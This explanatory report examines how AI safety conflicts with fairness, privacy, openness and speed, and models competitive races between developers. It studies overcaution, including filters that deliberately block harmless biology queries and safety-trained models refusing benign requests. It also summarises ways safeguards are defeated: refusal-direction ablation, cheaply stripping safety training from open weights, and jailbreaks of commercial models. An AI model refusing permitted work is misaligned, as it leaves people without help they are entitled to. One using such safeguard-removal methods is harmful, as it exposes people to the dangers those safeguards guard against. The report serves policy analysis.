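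Reasoning can also make a model less safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. Unsafe answers were more common with it on at every size, rising from 31.7% to 40.8% in one small model but by only 1.7 points in the largest. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 prompts reduced its unsafe output and largely preserved its mathematics score. Most of this research uses small open models, and frontier developers have better data and more staff, so it's hard to say how much ability their models lose through safety training.

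### Refusing more or releasing later

Filters that refuse one request in 2,000 barely affect customers. But Anthropic blocked far more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by "weeks or months".

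*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports independent measurements of the effect. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that a weaker model handled about 8% of the tasks in its main index. On a test of long tasks for agents, Fable refused about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found that Fable scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when the weaker model could step in, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Fable's overall score on Vals AI's index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The refusals would have made the model much less useful to biologists while barely affecting most other customers.

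Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with outside experts, retraining it and retesting it. In August it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research. In cybersecurity, however, Anthropic trained a stricter filter after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards in June. The new filter stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

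A crude filter can therefore help a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says it made Fable's safeguards "deliberately conservative" so that customers could have its other abilities faster. Scientists bear most of the burden of the extra refusals. This is a reasonable trade when the alternative is releasing dangerous biology skills to everyone, but a low refusal rate and a fast release can conflict even if filters use almost no computing.

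Testing takes time too. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking their final system, which is about 43 working weeks for one person or a little over four for ten people. The researchers also ran the filters in the background on real traffic for a month to count refusals, and more staff would not have shortened that month. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards.

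The computing power that filters need is now a poor reason to leave them out, and developers can probably avoid most of the loss in ability with better training methods. Neither problem explains why Grok 4.5's safeguards could be broken for $58. FAR.AI says that defences against every weakness it found already exist and that other developers use them, so xAI could have copied much of this work. It would still have had to train the filters, test them against attackers and count the harmless requests they blocked, which takes weeks while rivals are releasing models.

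## Which principles conflict with each other even without a race?

Competition explains only some of the hard choices that developers face. If a developer with no rivals and no launch date would still have to choose between two principles, competition did not create that conflict, though it may make it worse.

The conflict among fairness definitions would remain without a race, because it is mathematical. A lone developer would have one less reason to hide a reasoning model's chain of thought, since no rivals could train on it. The race only partly explains Anthropic's crude biology filter for Fable 5. A lone developer would also have lacked a precise filter at first, but it could have waited a few months for one without losing customers.

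Nobody can run this test on a real company. A frontier developer without rivals might also neglect safety for other reasons, for example because its customers had nowhere else to go. The test helps show where a conflict comes from, but it doesn't show that a monopoly would handle the conflict well.

### Testing for bias and protecting privacy

To check whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally, someone has to know or estimate the applicants' ethnicity. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts this. Article 9 bans processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless one of ten exceptions applies (Michael and Kostekoglou, *The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Sex and age are not on the list. An employer can therefore test for bias against women under the ordinary rules for personal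 data, but needs an exception to test for bias against an ethnic minority or people with an illness.

The EU AI Act provides a legal basis for such tests. Article 10(5) of the original Act gave it only to providers (the companies that develop a system), and only for "high-risk" systems such as hiring tools. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has since added Article 4a. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments extend the legal basis and were in force by 29 July 2026. For high-risk systems, according to the law firm DLA Piper, a provider may use sensitive data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The Commission's proposal also required companies to secure the data and delete it afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*.

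The main dispute was over how many companies should have this permission. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission wanted to give it to providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of all AI systems and models. This would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as hiring tools. The EU's data-protection authorities supported the idea in principle but had reservations about extending it beyond high-risk systems. The digital-rights network EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data. Its concern is reasonable, because every company that tests for bias this way holds a list of people's ethnicity or illnesses that could leak.

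Governments are also reconsidering the GDPR. EU member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 that would allow more personal data to be used for AI training, according to *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org. This change would not necessarily give auditors the ethnic data they lack.

A developer with no competitors would still have to balance fairness against privacy, because applicants want both. Removing names from the data doesn't fully protect privacy, since an unusual combination of age, job and postcode can still identify someone. Differential privacy offers stronger protection by adding random noise, so that the results reveal very little about any one person, but the noise makes small groups harder to study. Suppose an auditor adds a random error of about ten people to the number of applicants accepted from each group. This shifts the acceptance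 rate by about one percentage point in a group of 1,000, but by about 20 points in a group of 50, enough to hide serious discrimination or to suggest discrimination that isn't there.

### Publishing how safeguards work

Knowing how a safeguard works helps outsiders judge it, but it also helps attackers defeat it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An AI filter has no real equivalent of a key. An attacker with a copy of the filter can try thousands of prompts until one gets through, and the developer never sees the failed attempts that would normally reveal the attack.

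Secrecy can also leave weak defences undetected. In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that other researchers had proposed for image classifiers. Seven relied on hiding the information an attacker normally uses to adjust an image. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Publishing the defences made them easier to attack, but it also revealed that they had never been as strong as their inventors believed. If the inventors had kept them secret, users would have gone on trusting them until a malicious attacker found the same weakness.

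A lone developer would therefore still have to decide how much to publish, because criminals would read it too. Attack success rates, the number of attempts and the share of harmless requests refused help outsiders assess a safeguard without helping attackers much. The filter's parameters and the exact prompts that got past it would help attackers a great deal. FAR.AI made a similar distinction when it published what it cost to break each model but withheld some of the attacks.

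The no-rivals test can also help judge a company's explanation of its secrecy. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. A developer with no rivals would still have good reason to keep jailbreaks that work secret, but much less reason to hide how much computing power it used. Security is a weak explanation for withholding a fact that would help only a rival.

### Open release and control

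In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, so anyone can study and change the model. In "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models. In each, they found a single pattern in the numbers the model computes that largely determined whether it refused a request. When they erased the pattern, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. The researchers needed the weights to discover this, and others who have a model's weights can use the same method to remove its protections.

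Such changes are cheap. In "BadLlama" (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Filters around the model don't help, because someone who runs it privately can leave them out. The developer also can't take back the files. Anthropic could tighten Fable's cybersecurity filter for all its users at once, but when the developer of an open model releases a safer version, people with bad intentions will keep the old one.

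Even when developers release a model openly, they usually don't disclose its training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an openness index from Artificial Analysis on which most leading models score between 2 and 16 out of 100. Only two models earned any points for disclosing the data used in the main stage of training. Without that data, a researcher who has a model's weights can study its behaviour closely but can't check which books or medical records it was trained on.

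A lone developer would face this conflict too, because users, not rivals, strip out the protections. Competition can push either way. A company that is behind may release weights to win users, while one that is ahead may keep them private to protect its investment. Developers can also take a middle course, such as giving approved researchers supervised access to the weights, but this excludes most of the people who would otherwise find faults.

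### Where the AI Index claim comes from

Researchers have also tested conflicts between principles by changing a model to improve one quality and measuring what happens to the others. The AI Index concludes from such work that safety, fairness and privacy are "at odds with one another" and that techniques aimed at one quality "consistently degraded others". This broad conclusion is based on three studies, which support it to very different degrees.

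The most direct evidence comes from Kemmerzell and Schreiner's *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (2024). They trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs to label each person's gender, then changed the training to improve one quality at a time and measured the others.

| Change to the training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Privacy | Explainability, fairness and accuracy, with mixed effects on robustness |
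| Fairness methods | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Explainability and robustness, and in the other models fairness too |
| Local Gradient Alignment, a method for making explanations more stable | Explainability and robustness | Fairness, privacy and accuracy |
| Data augmentation, or training on more varied images | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

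Stanford HAI reports that differential privacy reduced accuracy by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. That is a worst case, and a model that labels faces is very different from a chatbot. But the design is sound for this question because the researchers changed one thing at a time and measured the same qualities before and after.

The AI Index also relies on a 2024 study by Cecchini and colleagues, who scored 11 language models for robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic language. GPT-4 had the highest robustness score, at 0.91 out of 1, while Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxic language, at 0.98. Mistral 7B was fairly robust but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic language. These scores can't show that robustness and safety conflict, because the models came from different companies and nobody changed one of them to see what it would lose. Mistral may simply have put less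 work into safety training.

In federated learning, institutions such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of patients' records. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares protecting those updates with noise and with encryption-based methods. Noise did the most harm to institutions with little data. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, Stanford HAI reports, stronger privacy reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at the hospitals with less data. Encryption kept performance more even but needed two to three times as much computing.

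"Fairness" in this study means that the model works about equally well for every participating institution. It doesn't measure whether the model treats men and women, or ethnic groups, alike. The institutions are simulated, and there are 50 by default, so splitting 4,320 scans among them would leave fewer than 90 each. Only 0.172% of transactions in the fraud data are fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be 99.8% accurate, which makes accuracy on that data almost useless for measuring a trade-off.

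The three studies are good evidence that adding noise to protect privacy can make models less fair and less accurate in narrow tasks. They give little support for including safety in the claim, because none of them measured how making a model safer affects its other qualities. The safety tax experiments are better evidence on safety. Stanford HAI itself notes that the three studies cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose systems.

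### Experiments on language models

Researchers have run some before-and-after tests on language models as well. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports 160 experiments with four techniques for reducing bias. Each experiment targeted one kind of stereotype and measured the effect on four. The researchers used a combined score called ICAT, which is

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) ÷ 50

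The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage of times the model prefers a sensible sentence to a meaningless one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of times it prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that goes against the stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The score improved significantly on the targeted stereotype in only 20.6% of cases, and got significantly worse on the other stereotypes in 31.5% of checks.

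A model's combined score can fall even as its bias decreases. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If a technique reduces its SS to 55 but also its LMS to 75, it scores 67.5, although it now favours stereotypes less. The experiments therefore show that the techniques often damage a model, but the combined score can't distinguish increased bias from weaker language ability.

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), researchers added a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push it towards truthful answers. The model became more truthful but less fair and less robust, and its general ability declined slightly.

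### Can better methods remove the trade-offs?

Many of these results may reflect the methods more than the principles. When a technique fails to improve its own target in four cases out of five, its side effects are weak evidence that the principles fundamentally conflict. The best counterexample comes from the same experiments that the AI Index cites, where robustness, explainability and accuracy all rose when Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained their classifiers on more varied images. This is probably because a model that sees many versions of a photograph learns to rely less on accidental details such as the lighting, which helps with all three.

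Better methods also help with open release. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from models' training data, instead of teaching the finished models to refuse. The models then resisted attempts to retrain them on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models were small, and they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

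Developers can ease other conflicts by spending more. Encryption protects fairness better than noise does, but the developer must pay for the extra computing, and a developer without rivals could take longer over it. Some conflicts will remain whatever the method, because no technique can make two mathematically incompatible fairness formulas agree or recall a file from everyone who has downloaded it.

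The larger surveys support a middle position. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviewed every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, and concluded that researchers should stop improving one or two in isolation. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trust in language models, reports that methods that improved either fairness or explainability did not reliably improve the other. This is a weaker finding than a conflict, since the two may sometimes improve together.

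Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on more than 120 language models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Privacy was nearly independent of the other qualities, which contradicts the idea that it generally conflicts with them. A developer can therefore improve privacy without giving up safety, but working on other qualities won't improve privacy as a side effect. GPT-5 ranked first overall and scored 3.8 points higher than its predecessor, but it scored 21.7 points lower on privacy. A release review that checked only the overall score would have missed that drop.

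## Why would competition lead a developer to take less care?

Safety work can be expensive even for a developer without rivals, but a developer with rivals also risks falling behind while it does that work. Suppose two companies each have a model that is nearly ready, and three more months of testing would catch serious faults. If one company tests while the other releases, customers may sign with the faster one, and investors and researchers may follow. If both test, neither falls behind. But neither can be sure what the other will do, so both may release early even though each would have preferred that both wait.

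This argument has two parts. First, being ahead brings a prize that one company can win only if another loses it. Second, a careless company bears only part of the damage it causes. If an AI accident leads governments to ban the technology, for example, the careful company loses its business too. Each company's care therefore partly benefits its competitors.

Economists and others have turned this argument into formal models, simplified games in which each player makes the choice that is best for itself given what the others do. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. These models can't show that real developers behave this way, but they can show which assumptions the argument depends on.

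### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

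A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster every team gets 0. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. The cut costs it about x/n, because it might now ruin a race it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

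s = µ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. The value of µ shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, the largest possible difference in skill is worth as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
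| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams, with enmity and, surprisingly, with how much teams know about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team at 0.6 with a rival at 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. If it knew nothing about capabilities, it wouldn't know that its rival was close.

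Enmity in this model depends on how much worse it is to lose than to win, which is partly a matter of money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two firms at full enmity pledge half the prize and regard the donation as half as bad as a disaster. With public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 52%, because the firms have less to win and so take more care.

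All of this depends on precautions slowing a team down. Some do, such as a month of testing on real traffic, but others, such as Anthropic's newer filters, barely do.

### Do more rivals make it worse?

In the Oxford model, adding teams increases the danger except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

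*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI changes from positive to negative for the firms, but they race anyway.

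Racing despite the danger can be rational for each firm. Suppose four firms compete for a prize worth 50, with a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm 100, whether or not it takes part. Each firm has a one-in-four chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so it expects 0.8 × 0.25 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = −10. A firm that drops out while the others continue at the same risk expects −20. Each firm is therefore right to stay in, even though all four would be better off if nobody raced. Dziuda gives this reason in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), and suggests that it helps explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it.

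In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms also spend more on safety, so limiting computing power could make it more dangerous.

Economists disagree about the effect of extra rivals. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about what firms choose and what they risk. The models mostly support the claim that some competition is more dangerous than none, but there is less support for the claim that more companies mean more danger.

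### How much of the haste comes from the prize?

A firm may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals or because it bears only part of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the research pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

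Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between these two probabilities. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared risk is removed first, and for 65% on average across the two orders. That average falls to 44% when Gan assumes a 25% catastrophe risk at full speed.

These percentages depend on uncertain assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into making models stronger. He then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value would make labs do so. Impatience and shared risk explain only a small part of that haste, so he attributes the rest to the contest. If real labs hurry for some other reason, such as optimism about the risk, his method would attribute that haste to the contest too. The calculation also fails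 if the period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then produces the assumed behaviour.

In Gan's model, labs normally use 5% of their computing for safety. If a rule raised this to 25% for every lab but didn't slow them down, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. This finding is useful even if the percentages are wrong, because it suggests that a company can do much more safety research and still build stronger models too quickly for that research to keep up.

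### Racing and pacing as rival equilibria

In the Oxford model, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers make such choices repeatedly and can see at least some of what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

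No disaster can happen while the stronger firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. In the simplest version the hazard is constant, so the danger is the same however far the firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A hazard of 0.5 per year means about a 39% chance of disaster in the first year.

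Each unit of capability a firm gains raises its profit by a, and each unit its rival gains lowers it by b, where a is larger than b. If both firms race, advancing at rate 1, each firm's profit grows at rate a − b. If both pace, advancing at g, the rate at which safety knowledge grows, each firm's profit grows at rate g(a − b) without any risk.

Racing adds (1 − g)(a − b) to each firm's profit growth, but it exposes both firms to the hazard. This amount is the lower cutoff. If the hazard is below it, a firm gains by racing whatever its rival does, so firms that start tied at the safety level can't keep pacing.

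The upper cutoff is (1 − g)a, the growth a leading firm gives up by slowing down to the pace of safety knowledge while its rival keeps racing. The leader gets no benefit from b, because the rival hasn't slowed, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays in front. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

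With a = 2 and b = 1, the cutoffs are:

| Speed of safety knowledge | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | Above 1.0 |
| g = 0.8 | Hazard below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |

At a hazard of 0.45, the firms race when safety research is slower (g = 0.5) and pace when it is faster (g = 0.8), because a firm then gives up less growth by waiting for it. More danger also favours pacing, because the disaster would destroy the firms' own profits.

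In the middle range, whether firms race depends on what they expect each other to do. With g = 0.5, a hazard of 0.75 and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its starting profit if both pace forever, and about 0.36 if both race forever. Both firms prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, they race. In a similar example, where the danger grows with the distance from safety, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 by racing at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396.

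In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind still races until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. Pacing also has to start before the leader gets too far ahead of safety knowledge. After that, waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much profit, so the leader keeps racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know the hazard exactly and agree about it, unlike real companies. They also can't speed up safety research or cut its budget. The model therefore describes firms advancing AI faster than safety knowledge grows, while the Oxford model describes firms skimping on safety.

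### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the middle range, each firm can pace because it expects a cheating rival to be caught. Suppose a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g) × L before anyone reacts. Its rival may then race too, but it can't close that gap.

In the example with a hazard of 0.75, Fudenberg and Koh's formula shows that pacing survives only if the lag is at most about 0.27 units of time, or a little over three months if a unit is a year. With a longer lag, both firms would still be better off if both paced, but each gains by cheating. The lag matters only in the middle range of hazards, because firms race at low hazards and pace at high ones whatever the lag.

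Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders see their unreleased models, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses once, so news that a rival is close can only push it to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms go on choosing, which lets them use the same news to punish cheating. Their assumption fits developers better, because developers make these choices many times. But the older result is still a fair warning about rankings that show a rival close behind, if nobody can see what that rival is doing about safety.

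### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an online experiment in which pairs of people played companies in a race. They analysed 338 participants. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, which tied players shared.

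A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. This follows an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which only careless players bear the risk.

The results supported neither of the two hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players with a 90% maximum didn't play Unsafe significantly less often than those with a 60% maximum, and a test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Yet in a nine-round game, the average length, two players who always play Safe get 59 each, while two who always play Unsafe can expect only 27 each at the 60% maximum and about 7 each at the 90% maximum.

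The finding in the title comes from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest pattern is that when a player had just played Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. Players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this applied only to players who had just played Safe, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

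A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careless in competition than they would be alone. It does suggest that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, as the models assume. That is more useful to know about a race already under way.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the game. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73% to 83% for three Gemini models. In games with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

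These results don't reliably rank the models by caution. In a separate check, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. Telling the same game as a different story, with the labels P and Q in place of Safe and Unsafe, changed how often it played Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. A model may just be reacting to the word "unsafe". The model results are even worse evidence about companies than the human results, which are already poor evidence.

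### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Neither player can therefore rely on the other's promise to hold back unless something enforces it. Whether the AI race fits this description depends on how dangerous its players think the race is.

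Suppose a company gains 10 if it wins and loses 90 if there is a disaster, and let p be the chance that whoever wins causes a disaster. If its rival holds back, the company expects 10(1 − p) − 90p from racing. That is negative once p is above 10%, so the company would rather hold back too. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and the company may as well compete for the prize. If p is 2%, the company would race whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10%, the two are in a coordination game, where each will hold back if it is confident that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range is also a coordination game, but it becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can hide their progress for long enough.

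Some work on races between states reaches a similar conclusion. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma and finds that adding cumulative shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) more directly disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing has large downsides, that its benefits may be overestimated, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

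This weakens the claim that companies have no choice. But restraint lasts only if every company thinks the danger is high. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable. A chief executive who puts the risk at 2% will race even if rivals put it at 30%, which gives those rivals a reason to race too.

### Customers who reward care

Most of these models leave customers out. The labs in Gan's model, for example, gain nothing from serving customers well. If buyers prefer a careful developer, taking care recovers some of the sales lost to the delay it causes. Business customers may already reward disclosure in this way, as the Transparency Index scores suggested.

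Customers can reward only the care they notice, though. A business can tell when an agent deletes the wrong files, so competition should push developers to fix that. It can't easily tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and if the safeguards work, it will never find out. Customers do notice when a filter blocks a harmless question about toxins. Competition for customers therefore encourages reliability much more than protection against rare disasters, and may penalise some of that protection.

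Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) find that firms may release too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait and learn from a rival's mistakes. They are more likely to release too early when their technologies are similar. Frontier developers train similar models on similar data, which suggests they will tend to rush, but a company with a new kind of product may well prefer to let somebody else go first.

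### Can one careful firm raise the standard for all?

The reactions between rivals that can lower standards could also raise them. A developer that takes more care while staying competitive can prompt its rivals to copy it, either because customers and staff come to expect that care or because its example shows that a firm can take care and still compete. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top".

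The models give this some support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. The Oxford model gives the same result. With two teams, full enmity, µ = 1 and unknown capabilities, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team binds itself to complete safety, its rival's best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to win. The chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The careful team wins only a third of the time instead of half, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its wins no longer carry any risk of disaster.

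It matters that the commitment is binding, because once the rival has raised its safety to 0.82, the careful team would do better by quietly lowering its own to about 0.7. If the rival expects this, it won't raise its safety as far. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is therefore a weak commitment.

Gan is less hopeful. When one lab in his model adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would if the same rule bound every lab. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up worse off. A careful firm is most likely to change its rivals' behaviour when it lowers the cost of care, for example by publishing a cheap filter. Rivals can use the filter without slowing down, so they have little reason to refuse it.

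### Harms that fall on outsiders

In nearly all these models, a disaster hurts the firms that caused it. That gives even a selfish firm some reason to be careful, and it is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model slow down when the danger is greater. Those firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

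The models fit bias badly because the harm falls on people outside the firm, such as rejected job applicants, so a larger harm gives the developer hardly any more reason to act. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the hazard to the firm is close to zero, so it races however badly others are harmed. Unlike in the middle range, the firms themselves gain from racing, so agreeing to slow down would not be in their interest.

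Suppose a fairness trial costs $200,000 and would prevent $5 million of harm to applicants. A developer that expects to pay for 2% of the harm, or $100,000, will skip the trial even if it has no rivals. One that expects to pay for half, or $2.5 million, will run the trial even if the delay loses it $1 million in sales to a competitor. Competition changes the decision only when the expected share is between these two. For example, a developer that expects to pay for 10%, or $500,000, would run the trial if it had no rivals but skip it if the delay would lose it $1 million in sales. This fits the shortage of bias audits in New York, where few employers were in a race with competitors.

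Secrecy is different because competition itself gives a developer a reason to keep quiet. It mostly harms customers and researchers, who are left not knowing. But secrecy about unreleased models can also hurt developers, because hidden progress makes it harder to pace development. Secrecy about copyrighted training data doesn't hurt them in this way.

Gan considers full openness, where every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the coordinated pace. He acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors. His model also covers only catastrophes that arise from development itself, so it leaves out harm done by people who misuse a published AI model.

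## When have developers weakened commitments under competitive pressure?

Since 2023, frontier developers have published safety promises and later changed some of them. These changes can be used to check the formal models against real companies. Some companies said they made a change because of their rivals. Others gave a different explanation or denied weakening anything.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

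In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever other companies did. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), allows OpenAI to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards.

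OpenAI set conditions for changing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

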